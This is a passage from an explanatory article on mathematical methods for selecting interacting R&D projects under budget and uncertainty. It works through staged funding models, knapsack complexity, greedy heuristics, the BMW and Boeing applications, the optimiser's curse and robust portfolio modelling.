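Suppose a funder has $10 million and two projects, F and G. Each project costs $2 million to start now and $6 million to continue next year. In between, a regulator will either allow a certain technique (state 1) or ban it (state 2), with equal probability. F uses the technique and pays $20 million in state 1 and $4 million in state 2. G uses a substitute and pays $5 million in state 1 and $15 million in state 2. Because the payoffs are in money, each unspent dollar adds one dollar to the funder's total.

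Let x_F and x_G record whether she starts each project. Let y_F1 equal 1 if she continues F in state 1, and define y_F2, y_G1 and y_G2 in the same way. The expected amount of money at the end, which she wants to maximise, is:

10 − 2x_F − 2x_G + ½(14y_F1 − y_G1) + ½(−2y_F2 + 9y_G2)

She can continue only what she has started, and she must stay within her budget in both states:

y_F1 ≤ x_F, y_F2 ≤ x_F, y_G1 ≤ x_G, y_G2 ≤ x_G

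2x_F + 2x_G + 6y_F1 + 6y_G1 ≤ 10

2x_F + 2x_G + 6y_F2 + 6y_G2 ≤ 10

There is only one x_F, not one for each state, because she has to decide whether to start F before she knows the ruling.

If she had to complete whatever she started, she could afford only one project. F would be the better choice and would leave her with an average of 14. If she starts F alone but stops after a ban, the average is 15. The best plan is to start both, then continue F if the regulator allows the technique and G if not. This gives an average of 17.5 and stays within her budget because she completes only one of the two projects.

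Now suppose G also benefits from the technique, so that it pays 15 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. If she starts both, she can continue only one in state 1, and neither is worth continuing in state 2. Her average falls to 13, so she should go back to starting F alone. Correlation matters even though the payoffs add up and she is indifferent to risk, because correlated projects need the second-year money at the same time.

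The full method allows several kinds of resource and lets income from one project pay for another. It can also include a penalty for risk, and Gustafsson concentrates on downside measures that keep the model linear. He reports that such models can typically be solved with, for example, 100 projects and 200 states. The method was new because, by his comparison, few earlier selection models let the funder react to new information or accounted for correlated outcomes. *Dynamic R&D investment policies* (1999) was another early attempt to combine staged funding with interactions. It includes both learning between projects and interactions between their cash flows, and shows that a firm may develop several projects even if it can use only one.

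Stopping projects early does not always make a programme safer. Parkkali describes an earlier model by Eeva Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder who wants as many breakthroughs as possible should start many projects and later abandon a large share of them. This lowers the portfolio's expected value, partly because evaluations cost money and abandoned projects have already used resources. Parkkali's own model adds projects of different sizes and a limit on short-term risk. In his simulations, conditional funding helped to control risk when the projects were large. With small projects, giving conditional funding a longer period and a larger share led to riskier policies, which he attributes to the decision model's inflexibility.

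### When funding changes the odds

In contingent portfolio programming, the funder's choices cannot affect the probabilities in the tree. This assumption is reasonable for a regulator's ruling or the price of oil, but research funding is often meant to change what will be possible later. Salo and colleagues remove the restriction in a method they call Decision Programming.

They start from a diagram of decisions and chance events, in which each chance event may depend on earlier decisions. A path is one complete history, with an outcome for every event and a choice for every decision. Multiplying the probabilities of its chance events gives p(s), the probability that path s would have if the funder's plan allowed it. A yes-or-no variable z records what she will do in each situation she might face. The model then sets the path's actual probability, π(s), with these constraints:

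π(s) ≤ p(s), and π(s) ≤ z for every decision on the path

π(s) ≥ p(s) + (sum of the z's on the path) − (number of decisions)

π(s) equals p(s) if her plan includes every decision on path s, and zero otherwise. The objective sums π(s) times the value of the path over all paths, and it is linear because the values are known in advance.

The number of paths grows very quickly if every project is a separate decision. Salo and colleagues avoid this in an example about a technology platform. In the first stage, a company chooses technology projects that produce patents. The number of patents affects how competitive the platform becomes. The company observes the platform's competitiveness and then chooses application projects. The platform's market share depends on its competitiveness and the number of applications.

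Invented figures show why the stages have to be planned together. Let a small technology programme cost 2 and give a 30% chance of high competitiveness, while a large one costs 6 and gives a 70% chance. The expected profit from the applications, after their own costs and averaged over market share, is:

| Competitiveness | Few applications | Many applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2 | −1 |
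| High | 5 | 17 |

The company should develop many applications if competitiveness is high and few if it is low. With this policy, the large technology programme is worth 0.7 × 17 + 0.3 × 2 − 6 = 6.5, and the small one is worth 4.5. But if the company can afford only a few applications, the large programme is worth −1.9 and the small one 0.9. The company therefore needs to know how many applications it will be able to afford before it can judge the technology projects.

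In the model, the company first chooses a bracket for the number of patents, such as 10 to 19, and later a bracket for the number of applications. The paths contain only these two choices, the level of competitiveness and the market share. With three possibilities for each there are 81 paths, whether the company has ten candidate projects or two hundred. A second layer of yes-or-no variables selects the individual projects. For patent bracket i, let zᵢ = 1 if the company chooses that bracket, and let xᵢₜ = 1 if it funds technology project t under that choice. If project t produces Oₜ patents and there are n technology projects, the constraints are:

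Σₜ xᵢₜ ≤ n·zᵢ

lower limit of bracket i ≤ Σₜ Oₜxᵢₜ < upper limit of bracket i, whenever zᵢ = 1

The first constraint prevents the company from funding projects under a bracket it has not chosen, and the second requires the projects to deliver the promised number of patents. The company chooses application projects after seeing how the technology turned out, so their constraints are similar but use separate variables for each patent bracket and level of competitiveness. Budget limits and prerequisites can be added as usual.

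A drawback of the brackets is that the odds depend only on the number of patents, so two patents that are useless without each other count the same as two that duplicate each other. A funder who cares about particular combinations would have to describe the first stage by the capabilities it delivers, and each additional capability multiplies the number of paths.

Salo and colleagues give the equations for the platform example but no numerical solution. Their timings come from other problems. In one of these, up to nine separate decisions about reinforcing a structure, each based on its own uncertain report, jointly determine the chance that the structure fails. With eight decisions, solving the model took 8,474 seconds on average. Requiring the path probabilities to sum to one, which lets the solver rule out bad solutions sooner, cut this to 269 seconds. With nine decisions, the model had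 over a million path probabilities. Solving it took 29 minutes on average with this requirement, and without it the solver found no solution within the seven-hour limit.

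## How hard are these models to solve, and when does a simple rule suffice?

A funder's problem is hard when nobody knows how to avoid searching most of the possible portfolios. There are 2ⁿ portfolios for n projects, but that number alone does not make the problem hard. A funder with a hundred independent projects and enough money for all of them can find the best portfolio by looking at each project once and accepting those worth more than they cost.

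Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Nobody has found a fast method for any of the problems known as NP-hard, and most researchers believe that none exists. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, and so is any model that includes it as a special case. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a computer may solve a particular knapsack problem with a hundred projects in a fraction of a second.

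### Branch and bound

The standard exact method for integer programs is branch and bound, which uses the linear relaxation to rule out many portfolios at once:

1. Solve the relaxation to get an upper bound.
2. If the solution contains a fraction of a project, split the problem into two cases, one that accepts the project in full and one that rejects it.
3. Solve the relaxation again for each case. If the solution has no fractions, compare it with the best whole portfolio so far and keep the better one.
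4. Discard any case that is unaffordable, or whose bound is no higher than the value of the best whole portfolio so far. Split the remaining cases in the same way until none are left.

For the four independent projects and the budget of 10, the search goes like this:

| Case | Relaxed solution | Bound | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decisions yet | A and 4/5 of B | 19.6 | Split on B |
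| Accept B | B and 5/6 of A | 19.5 | Split on A |
| Accept B and A | Unaffordable | – | Discard |
| Accept B, reject A | B and C | 18.5 | Keep as best so far |
| Reject B | A and 4/5 of C | 19.2 | Split on C |
| Reject B and C | A and D | 17 | Discard |
| Reject B, accept C | C and 5/6 of A | 19 | Split on A |
| Reject B, accept C and A | Unaffordable | – | Discard |
| Reject B and A, accept C | C and D | 14 | Discard |

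Examining nine cases instead of 16 portfolios saves little work, but the savings can grow quickly with the number of projects. Discarding a case with fifty undecided projects eliminates about 10¹⁵ portfolios. How often the search can discard a case depends on how close the bounds are to the best values actually achievable. At worst, it still examines a large share of all portfolios.

The funder can also stop early and know the most she could gain by continuing. After the fourth row she has a portfolio worth 18.5, and the only remaining case has an upper bound of 19.2, so no portfolio can beat hers by more than 0.7.

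### Independent projects with one budget

Djeumou Fomeni and Letchford (2014) note in *A dynamic programming heuristic for the quadratic knapsack problem* that dynamic programming solves the ordinary knapsack problem in time proportional to the number of projects multiplied by the budget. The simplest version keeps a table of the best value for every whole-number budget, rather than the list of sets that Weingartner and Ness used. For each new project and each budget, it compares leaving the project out with paying for it and spending the rest as well as possible on earlier projects.

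With a hundred projects and a budget of $10 million in units of $10,000, the program makes about 100,000 comparisons, but it makes a billion if it counts every dollar. The method is therefore fast only when the costs are small whole numbers, though a funder can usually round them. Several budgets are a bigger obstacle, because a full table for five yearly budgets of 1,000 units each would need about 10¹⁵ entries.

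### Prerequisites and complements without a budget

Suppose the funder has no fixed budget but pays a charge for each unit she spends, perhaps because the money has a known value elsewhere, and she wants the portfolio with the highest value after these charges. The problem then stays easy to solve, however many prerequisites and positive interactions there are. J. M. W. Rhys and Michel Balinski showed this for shared costs in separate papers in 1970, and in 1976 Jean-Claude Picard extended the method to prerequisites in general.

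Take three projects that each cost 1. P and Q are worth nothing separately but 10 together, while R is worth 1 and interacts with neither. The charge is 3 per unit. The method draws the problem as a network of pipes from a source to a sink:

- A pipe of capacity 10, the value of the pair, runs from the source to a junction.
- Two pipes of unlimited capacity run from the junction to P and to Q.
- Pipes of capacity 3, the charge, run from P and from Q to the sink.
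- A pipe of capacity 2, the loss from funding R, runs from R to the sink.

A cut is a set of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink, and the minimum cut has the smallest total capacity. Cutting the first pipe, which has capacity 10, means giving up the bonus. Cutting the pipes from P and Q to the sink, which have a total capacity of 6, means paying both charges. Nobody can cut an unlimited pipe, so the funder cannot keep the bonus and pay for only one of the two projects. The minimum cut has capacity 6, so she funds P and Q for a net value of 10 − 6 = 4. She rejects R, which has no pipe from the source. If P also needed another project, the network would include an unlimited pipe from P to that project.

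The minimum cut equals the largest flow the pipes can carry from source to sink, and fast methods exist for calculating this flow. The model's linear relaxation also always has a best solution without fractions, so branch and bound would not need to branch. Hochbaum, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *A Fast and Effective Breakpoints Heuristic Algorithm for the Quadratic Knapsack Problem*, took 2.9 seconds to calculate minimum cuts for a range of charges on a problem with 10,000 items and 6.4 million positive interactions.

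Substitutes can make the problem hard even without a budget limit. Suppose every project has a net value of 1 and each pair of overlapping projects funded subtracts 2. The best portfolio is then the largest group of projects with no overlaps, and finding such a group is NP-hard.

A budget also makes the problem hard, though the funder can sometimes avoid this difficulty by varying the charge. In the example, the best portfolio is empty when the charge is above 5, contains P and Q when it is between 1 and 5, and contains all three projects when it is below 1. Each of these portfolios is also the best one for a budget equal to its cost, so the funder has exact answers for budgets of 2 and 3. But no charge makes R alone the best portfolio, though it is the best choice for a budget of 1. For such budgets, Hochbaum and colleagues start from the nearest portfolios that the minimum cuts provide,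 then add or remove projects one at a time.

### Substitutes and the greedy rule

The greedy rule adds one project at a time, always the one with the highest marginal value per unit of cost. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that under certain conditions it always achieves at least about 63% of the best possible value:

- All projects cost the same, and the funder chooses a fixed number of them, k.
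- An empty portfolio is worth nothing, and adding a project never lowers the portfolio's value.
- Returns diminish, so a project never adds more to a portfolio than it would have added to a smaller portfolio contained in it.

To prove the guarantee, let V be the value of the best portfolio and G the value of the funder's portfolio so far. If she added all k projects of the best portfolio to her own, she would gain at least V − G. Because returns diminish, the k projects' separate marginal values add up to at least V − G, so one of them must add at least (V − G)/k. The greedy rule picks a project that adds at least that much, so each step closes at least 1/k of the gap between G and V. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V. The rule therefore guarantees at least 75% of V for two projects and about 65% for ten, and the guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows.

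For example, suppose a funder can pay for two of three surveys. The first covers ten countries, the second covers ten others, and the third covers eleven, with five from each group and one more. Under the greedy rule, the funder picks the third survey and then either of the others, which adds five countries, for a total of 16. The first two surveys together would have covered 20, so the rule achieves 80% of the best possible coverage.

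Alternative routes to the same result also have diminishing returns. Adding another route helps only if it succeeds when all the others fail, and there are fewer such cases as the portfolio grows. This is true even if the routes' outcomes are correlated, so the guarantee applies as long as the routes cost the same and only one success is needed.

The guarantee fails when costs differ. With a budget of 10, suppose one project costs 1 and is worth 2, while another costs 10 and is worth 10. The greedy rule selects the first project because it has the better ratio, which leaves too little money for the second. For independent projects, an easy repair is to take the better of the greedy portfolio and the most valuable single project she can afford. The relaxation funds the projects at the top of the list and part of one more, so these two options together are worth at least as much as the best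 portfolio, and the better one is worth at least half as much as the best portfolio.

### Complements under a budget

The greedy rule has no such guarantee when projects are complements. Suppose P and Q are worth 10 together but nothing apart, and R is worth 1. Each project still costs 1, and the funder has a budget of 2. The rule takes R first because neither P nor Q adds any value on its own. Neither adds anything to R either, so she ends with a portfolio worth 1, when P and Q would have given her 10. The rule would take R first however much the pair was worth, so its portfolio can be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

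She can fix this by letting the rule add one or two projects at each step. P and Q together offer 5 per unit of cost, compared with 1 for R, so she now picks them and gets 10.

The repaired rule still fails when three projects need one another. Suppose the budget is 3, and P, Q and a new project, S, are worth 10 if she funds all three but nothing otherwise. Every pair from this group is worth 0, so the rule again takes R. No single project or pair adds any value for the remaining 2, so the rule ends with 1 instead of 10. Testing triples would fix this case, but it would fail when four projects need one another. The number of groups to test also grows quickly. A hundred projects form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four. If she already knows that P, Q and S need one another, she can treat them as a single project that costs 3.

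The quadratic knapsack problem, named in 1980, is the general problem of choosing projects under one budget when each project has its own value and pairs earn a bonus if chosen together. Its uses include choosing sites for satellite stations to maximise the traffic between them.

One special case shows why choosing interacting projects is so difficult. Suppose every project costs 1 and has no value alone, some pairs are worth 1 together, and the budget is k. The funder wants the k projects with the most valuable pairs among them, which is the densest-k-subgraph problem. No known fast method guarantees any fixed percentage of the best value, however small. Rounding costs to whole numbers, which helped with independent projects, does not help here because the numbers are already small whole numbers. Dynamic programming is no longer exact either, since it can discard part of the best portfolio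 when projects interact.

Many practical methods therefore look for a good portfolio without proving that it is the best. Srivastava, Verma and Singh (2026), in *A steady-state genetic algorithm with multi-ratio seeding and pair exchange*, identify two common reasons these methods get stuck, and both appear in the original four-project example.

One simple rule is to rank projects by value per unit of cost. No single power of cost works for every problem, so Srivastava and colleagues also try dividing value by cost raised to various powers between 0.5 and 3. If the funder divides by the square of the cost, B and C come first and second, and she finds the best portfolio immediately.

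The other is that a search may consider only one swap at a time. Starting from A and D, worth 17, swapping D for B would raise the value but exceed the budget, while swapping A for C would lower the value to 14. A search that makes only affordable improvements would therefore stop at A and D. Making both swaps together gives B and C, worth 18.5. Srivastava and colleagues allow such double swaps in a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of good portfolios and combines them. On 144 large test problems, it improved the best known value in 20 and matched it in the others. These comparisons with earlier results do not prove that any of the portfolios is optimal.

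### How large a problem can exact methods solve?

Exact methods for the quadratic knapsack problem have improved slowly. According to Srivastava and colleagues, a 1999 algorithm called Quadknap solved problems with up to 400 items, and a 2007 method reached about 1,500, though its code is no longer available. *A Cut-and-Branch Algorithm for the Quadratic Knapsack Problem*, by Djeumou Fomeni, Kaparis and Letchford, presents a newer method that improves the relaxation before branch and bound. It solves standard test problems with up to 800 items within five hours.

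Suppose the budget for P, Q and R is 1. In the relaxation, the funder can accept half of P and half of Q and collect half of their bonus, which gives a bound of 5, although the best portfolio is R, worth 1. Djeumou Fomeni and colleagues add constraints that apply the budget to each project's partners. If the funder accepts P, she has nothing left for Q, so the new constraint rules out any bonus for the pair. The bound then falls to 1, which R already achieves, so the search ends. Their program adds several kinds of constraint like this, removes product variables that cannot be part of a better solution, and passes the smaller problem to a standard solver.

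The number of items is a poor measure of difficulty. Hochbaum and colleagues report that the same method took up to five hours on hidden-clique problems with only 200 items, in which a group of items that all pair with one another is hidden among many other pairs. The commercial solver Gurobi found the best solution to almost all of their sparse team-formation problems within two minutes, including some with more than 9,000 people. In the largest of these, fewer than 0.2% of the possible pairs had any value together, so the solver needed relatively few product variables. When about one pair in eight had value, Gurobi did poorly within the same time limit on team-formation problems with 2,000 people or more.

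A research funder's problem will often be closer to the sparse kind. For example, if thirty pairs interact among 200 candidate projects, that is only 0.15% of the 19,900 possible pairs. An ordinary solver should usually solve a problem of this size, but many yearly budgets or staged decisions could make it much harder.

### Simple rules in simulations

Simple rules do very well on some test problems and badly on others. Hochbaum and colleagues tested a greedy method that runs once from each starting item, as time permits, and keeps the best result. Its average deviation from the best known value was 0.05% on their large random problems and 49% on the sparse team-formation problems. This measure can exceed 100%, so it is not the share of value lost. The cause is similar to that of the failure with P, Q and R. Many people in the team-formation problems belong to separate groups. Once the method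 has used up one group, nobody from another group adds any value at first, so it chooses the next person arbitrarily.

Good results on random problems are also weaker evidence that a method is good than they appear. Joachim Schauer showed in 2016 that when the pairwise bonuses are drawn independently, even taking the cheapest items first gets close to the best value as the problem grows.

For research portfolios, the most relevant test is *Fast and frugal heuristics for portfolio decisions with positive project interactions* (Durbach, Algorta and colleagues, 2020). It simulated choices among 50 projects whose costs were roughly proportional to their separate values. Budgets ranged from 10% to 90% of the cost of funding everything. Only ten of the projects interacted, in overlapping groups (ten pairs, eight triples, six groups of four and two groups of five). A portfolio that contained a whole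 group earned a bonus of 0%, 50% or 100% of the group's combined value, depending on the simulation. With the 100% bonus, interactions provided on average between 36% and 65% of the best portfolio's value, depending on the budget.

Durbach and colleagues compared nine simple rules with the exact optimum and with random portfolios. Two rules stood out. Added Value is the greedy rule with all interactions included. Unit Value with Synergy uses only whether each project has any positive interaction. Projects that do are funded first, in order of their separate value per unit of cost. With a budget of 30% of the total cost, Added Value achieved 85% and Unit Value with Synergy 80% of what the paper calls the available gains, a term it does not define. Rules that ignored interactions did much worse.

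These results probably depend on how the test was designed. The ten interacting projects made up about a fifth of the total cost, so with a budget of 30% the second rule could usually fund all of them and earn every bonus. If forty projects had interacted, knowing which ones they were would have helped much less. Unlike P and Q, the projects also had values of their own, so the greedy rule could select from a group before it could earn the bonus. The second rule would correctly choose P and Q over R, but it would also choose them if their bonus were only 0.5.

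Durbach and colleagues recommend simple rules for funders who cannot assess all the interactions among their projects, not as a way to save computing time. If a funder has tens or hundreds of projects and can assess all their interactions, they advise using an exact method. With 50 projects, there are about 2.4 million possible interactions among groups of two to five. If the funder ends up choosing ten projects, the greedy rule needs about 16,000 of these, including 445 of the 1,225 pairs, which is still far too many to ask experts about. The second rule could need as few as one question per project, if people can answer it reliably.

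In a laboratory experiment, the same researchers asked students to choose portfolios on a computer that updated the total value after each change. Without interactions, 51 of 73 students found a best portfolio. When some projects interacted, and students had to find out which by trying them, only 16 of 74 did. Those 16 added or removed projects 17.6 times on average, compared with 7.7 for the whole group.

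## What happened when the models were used, and how far can their answers be trusted?

Boeing had a list of projects for improving how it developed products, and some depended on others. Dickinson's MIT thesis, *Technology portfolio management* (1999), deals with choosing among such projects, and Dickinson, Thornton and Graves (2001) published a journal version under the same title. They argue that the available selection methods worked only if projects were independent and the company evaluated them in a single funding cycle. Their model covers several time periods and records the dependencies in a square table called a dependency matrix.

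A simple version of the idea works as follows. Each project i has a minimum benefit level mᵢ, the share of its revenue that it would earn if the company funded none of the projects it relies on. The table gives a weight wᵢⱼ for how much project i relies on project j, and the weights in each row sum to one. If the company funds project i, the share of its revenue that it earns is:

mᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)(wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ)

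Suppose a new design tool would earn 60% of its full revenue on its own, and the rest depends on a parts database (weight ¾) and a training course (weight ¼). The tool would earn 90% with only the database, 70% with only the course and 100% with both. The company can compare the cost of funding the course with the 10% of revenue the tool would lose without it.

Managers may find it easier to estimate what share of a benefit would remain than to put a figure on a synergy. Multiplying that share by the project's revenue and by xᵢ gives a sum of product terms for pairs of projects, so the model is a nonlinear integer program. Dickinson and colleagues also designed it to balance risk, cost and benefit across the portfolio. After finding the best portfolio, the team could quickly calculate the effect of small changes to it.

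A formula that prorates revenue cannot express the requirement that two supporting projects both go ahead. Suppose a product costs 6 and is worth 30, but only if the company also funds two tests that cost 4 each and have no other use. With a minimum benefit level of zero and equal weights, the formula values the product at 15 when only one test is funded, although its true value is then zero. With a budget of 10, a company using the formula would choose the product and one test over an independent project worth 12, and would earn nothing. The model needs a prerequisite constraint for each test. If either test alone would be enough, the formula undervalues the product when only one is funded, because it still counts only half the revenue.

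The formula also counts every funded project as a success, though this is easier to correct. If the database has an 80% chance of working, the company can multiply the database's weight by 0.8.

### What BMW kept and what it dropped

In the late 1990s, BMW's transmission predevelopment group had 80 project ideas and too few engineers to pursue them all. Loch, Pich and colleagues (2001) describe in *Selecting R&D Projects at BMW* how they built an integer program for the group and how much of it the group adopted.

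The engineers had previously chosen projects mostly by experience and personal enthusiasm, and fewer than half of the new technologies they developed ended up in vehicles. A fuel-saving design, for example, might be dropped after somebody drove the prototype and complained about the noise and cost. A new manager from outside the transmission unit wanted a more systematic method for 80% of the group's resources. He left the other 20% for projects driven by individual initiative.

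The group defined 41 measurable criteria and estimated how far BMW's current transmissions fell short of the target on each. The engineers then estimated how much each project would narrow or widen each gap. Let Gⱼ be the gap on criterion j, bᵢⱼ the amount by which project i narrows it, and Sⱼ the shortfall that remains. The program minimises a weighted sum of the shortfalls within three years of staff capacity, subject to:

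Sⱼ ≥ Gⱼ − (b₁ⱼx₁ + b₂ⱼx₂ + … + bₙⱼxₙ) and Sⱼ ≥ 0

The second inequality means that a portfolio earns nothing for exceeding a target.

No project needed another to be feasible, and the engineers found no significant case in which one project's market benefit depended on another. Loch and colleagues attribute this partly to the design of a transmission and partly to each project's narrow focus on a particular subsystem. The model needed only ten constraints for mutually exclusive projects.

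But interactions still arise from the shortfall formula. If the gap in fuel economy is 20 and each of two projects would narrow it by 15, together they remove only 20, so they are substitutes. Projects can also be complements. Suppose the noise gap is 10, a quieter gear set would improve noise by 15, and a new transmission would worsen it by 5. Alone, the gear set reduces the shortfall by 10 and the transmission increases it by 5. Together they reduce it by 10, more than the 5 obtained by adding their separate effects, because the gear set's surplus improvement cancels the transmission's extra noise.

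The group first used the model to compare an improved four-speed automatic with a continuously variable transmission, which has no fixed gears. Senior managers looked at a chart of the gaps and the new transmission's effect on each, including its problems with noise, space and manufacturing cost. They approved the group's proposal without considering staff requirements or interactions. The table of projects and criteria then became the group's standard tool, but the group never used the optimiser to choose a portfolio, and its manager avoided the word "optimization" outside the group.

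One reason was that small changes in the estimates could replace much of the best portfolio while barely changing the total shortfall. The engineers estimated in round numbers such as 10, 20 and 30, so many portfolios had almost the same total, and some tied. Slightly altering the criteria weights would have broken the ties, but the group considered this arbitrary.

The program also gave a single portfolio without showing how it would perform if a technology failed or demand changed. Loch and colleagues wrote a simulation to explore this, but the group had no time to learn another method. Even with three projects and three criteria, the engineers could not follow the algorithm. The algorithm stopped at different optimal portfolios depending on its starting point, and some made less sense to the engineers than others. This suggests that the engineers cared about something the 41 criteria did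 not capture.

A common explanation for such partial adoption is that the model leaves out too much, such as uncertainty or strategic fit, so optimising would bring little benefit for a lot of extra work. If so, a better model would be more widely used. Loch and colleagues instead draw on research on technology transfer to argue that a written formula does not convey everything people need to know to use a method like integer programming, so they need repeated help from somebody who already understands it. The academics and engineers had both set aside limited time, and when it ran out the group kept the parts it had mastered.

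One company's experience cannot settle which explanation is right, and Loch and colleagues were assessing their own model. More teaching might have convinced the engineers that an algorithm can stop at different portfolios of equal value without being faulty, but it would not have made the best portfolio more stable. The group also had less need for an optimiser at first, because it assumed that interactions and staff limits did not matter much. It became interested in optimisation again when staff became scarcer. By then the manager reckoned he had got about 80% of what he wanted without it.

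### Did the models choose better projects?

In *Analytical Effectiveness of Mathematical Models for R&D Project Selection*, Souder (1973) used planning data from thirty real projects to test four mathematical programming models for choosing which projects to fund and how much to spend on each. He compared the models' allocations with a pro-rata allocation, the one management had actually used, and the best one in hindsight, given which projects had succeeded. He concluded that the models could be effective aids if managers used them at the right stages of a project's life, and that the best choice of model depended on the manager's objectives.

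A model can beat a pro-rata allocation without being very good, since dividing the budget among indivisible projects can make all of them fail. The best allocation in hindsight is too demanding a comparison, because no model could be expected to match it. Suppose each of ten projects costs 1 and has an independent 50% chance of being worth 10, and is otherwise worth nothing. With a budget of 5, any five projects chosen in advance are worth 25 on average, but a funder who knew the outcomes could choose projects worth about 44 on average.

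This leaves management's own allocation as the most informative comparison, though it has flaws too. Only projects that were carried out have recorded outcomes, so the test cannot show whether a model would have found good projects among the rejected proposals. Management's spending may also have affected the outcomes. If a project failed because management gave it too little money, the test penalizes a model that would have funded it properly.

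Souder's companion study, *Utility and Perceived Acceptability of R&D Project Selection Models* (1973), examined three kinds of model in five organisations, all of which maximised expected value. Souder compared the value of the models' portfolios with that of the managers' own, using profit, return on investment, spending on failures and money left unspent. One kind of model did well in all five organisations, but managers found it acceptable in only two. Souder judged the models largely irrelevant to the decisions studied. A model's usefulness generally mattered little to whether managers would adopt it, so low adoption is weak evidence that the models choose badly.

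Some organisations have since used optimisation for large decisions. Liesiö (2008), in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*, cites influential applications in military planning, hospital investment and product release planning. But he reports that simple scoring methods remained widely used, perhaps because they are transparent and easy to apply.

### How many estimates does a model need?

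BMW's 80 projects form 3,160 pairs. An expert who spent one minute on each pair would need almost 53 hours, and would still not have considered any of the 82,160 groups of three. A dependency matrix for 80 projects has 6,320 entries to fill in, because one project may depend on another without the reverse being true. Even if most of the entries are zero, as they may be, someone has to identify the nonzero ones.

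BMW's table of 80 projects and 41 criteria had 3,280 entries, slightly more than the number of pairs of projects. But each project affected only about four or five criteria, so the engineers had to estimate only roughly 320 to 400 numbers. The shortfall formula then calculated the overlaps with no further input from them. A funder who can list what her projects are supposed to achieve should probably start with that list too, and add interactions between particular pairs only where it misses something.

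Many organisations avoid the problem by adding up the projects' separate values. Liesiö, Kee and Malo (2024) call this perhaps the most common approach and note that it only requires questions about individual projects, not about portfolios. However, it assumes that every interaction in value is zero, which is itself an estimate.

Including more interactions can make the estimate of a portfolio's total value less accurate. A portfolio of 20 projects contains 190 pairs. Suppose the errors in the estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 for each project's separate value and 0.5 for each interaction. The error in the sum of the separate values then has a standard deviation of √20 × 1 = 4.5, and the error in the sum of the interactions has a standard deviation of √190 × 0.5 = 6.9. If the experts also overstate every interaction by 0.1, the portfolio appears to be worth 19 more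 than it is. A funder can limit these errors by leaving an interaction at zero unless somebody can explain how it arises.

### The optimiser's curse

When a funder selects the projects with the highest estimates, those estimates are too high on average, even if the estimates across all projects are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so somebody who picks that option and believes its estimate will get, on average, 0.85 less than they expected.

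The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed the published figures for this effect but not the pattern.

The same thing happens with portfolios. Suppose 80 projects cost the same and are each worth 10, but the estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the funder picks the 20 projects with the highest estimates, those estimates will be about 2.5 too high on average. The portfolio will appear to be worth about 250 when it is worth 200.

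Any other 20 projects would have been worth the same, so this funder has not chosen badly, but her forecast is wrong. That matters if she uses it to decide whether the whole programme is worth its cost. The curse can also lead to bad choices if some estimates are less reliable than others. Speculative projects with large errors are then more likely to have very high estimates, so too many of them get funded.

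Including interactions gives the optimiser many more chances to choose projects because of an estimation error. Suppose none of the 3,160 pairs really interacts, but the experts' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will typically be about 1.8. In the four-project example, a synergy of only 1.5 between A and D changes the best portfolio.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before comparing them. In a simple version, the funder moves each estimate towards the average for similar projects:

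adjusted estimate = average + k × (estimate − average), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values among similar projects, and σ² is the variance of the estimate's error. An unreliable estimate has a large σ², so it moves far towards the average. In a hierarchical version, the funder also estimates the average and the spread from the whole group of projects. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that a paper on multilevel decision trees took a similar hierarchical approach a year after Smith and Winkler's article, but that other researchers had cited the paper only three times in nearly 20 years.

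Suppose B comes from a new team, and projects from such teams are worth 6 on average. If τ² and σ² are equal, k is ½ and B's estimate falls from 9.5 to 7.75. B and C are then worth 16.75 together, slightly less than the 17 from A and D, so the best portfolio changes. If all the projects had cost the same and had the same average and the same k, the adjustment would have lowered the forecast without changing the projects' order.

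An estimated synergy may need a larger adjustment. If synergies average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, k is 0.2, so an estimate of 3 falls to 0.6, well below the 1.5 needed to change the choice. But this formula assumes that true synergies follow a normal distribution. If most pairs do not interact and a few interact strongly, it will shrink the few real synergies too much. For example, if a satellite cannot work without a certain power supply, the estimate of that dependency should not fall to a fifth because most satellite projects are independent.

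The funder also needs evidence for τ² and σ². A company that has kept its old forecasts can compare them with what the projects earned. A public funder may have no agreed measure of what past projects were worth and very few records of interactions, so her k will itself be a rough judgement.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Experts who cannot give a reliable figure may still be able to give a range. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, developed robust portfolio modelling to work with such ranges. One portfolio dominates another if it is worth at least as much for every combination of values within the ranges, and more for at least one combination. The method finds all the affordable portfolios that no other affordable portfolio dominates.

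The comparison uses the same value of each input for both portfolios. For example, if C is certain to be worth more than D, then B and C dominate B and D, however uncertain B's value is. Comparing the two totals as separate ranges could miss this, because the ranges may overlap.

A project's core index is the share of non-dominated portfolios that contain it. The funder can accept core projects, which have an index of 1, and reject exterior projects, which have an index of 0. The rest are borderline. Better information about core or exterior projects would not change any of these decisions, so she should focus further study on the borderline ones.

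The extension by Liesiö and colleagues covers interactions, uncertain costs and different budgets. It treats a synergy as an artificial project whose value can be a range. If no non-dominated portfolio includes the synergy, the funder can ignore it.

In the four-project example, suppose the synergy between A and D lies between 0 and 3, and the other figures are certain. With a budget of 10, B and C are together worth 18.5, while A and D are worth between 17 and 20. A and D are the better pair only if the synergy exceeds 1.5. Neither pair dominates the other, and each project is in only one pair, so all four projects are borderline with a core index of ½. If the synergy could be at most 1.4, B and C would be core projects, and A and D would be exterior.

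The budget also determines whether the uncertainty matters:

| Budget | Non-dominated portfolios | Core projects | Borderline projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | B and D | B, D | None |
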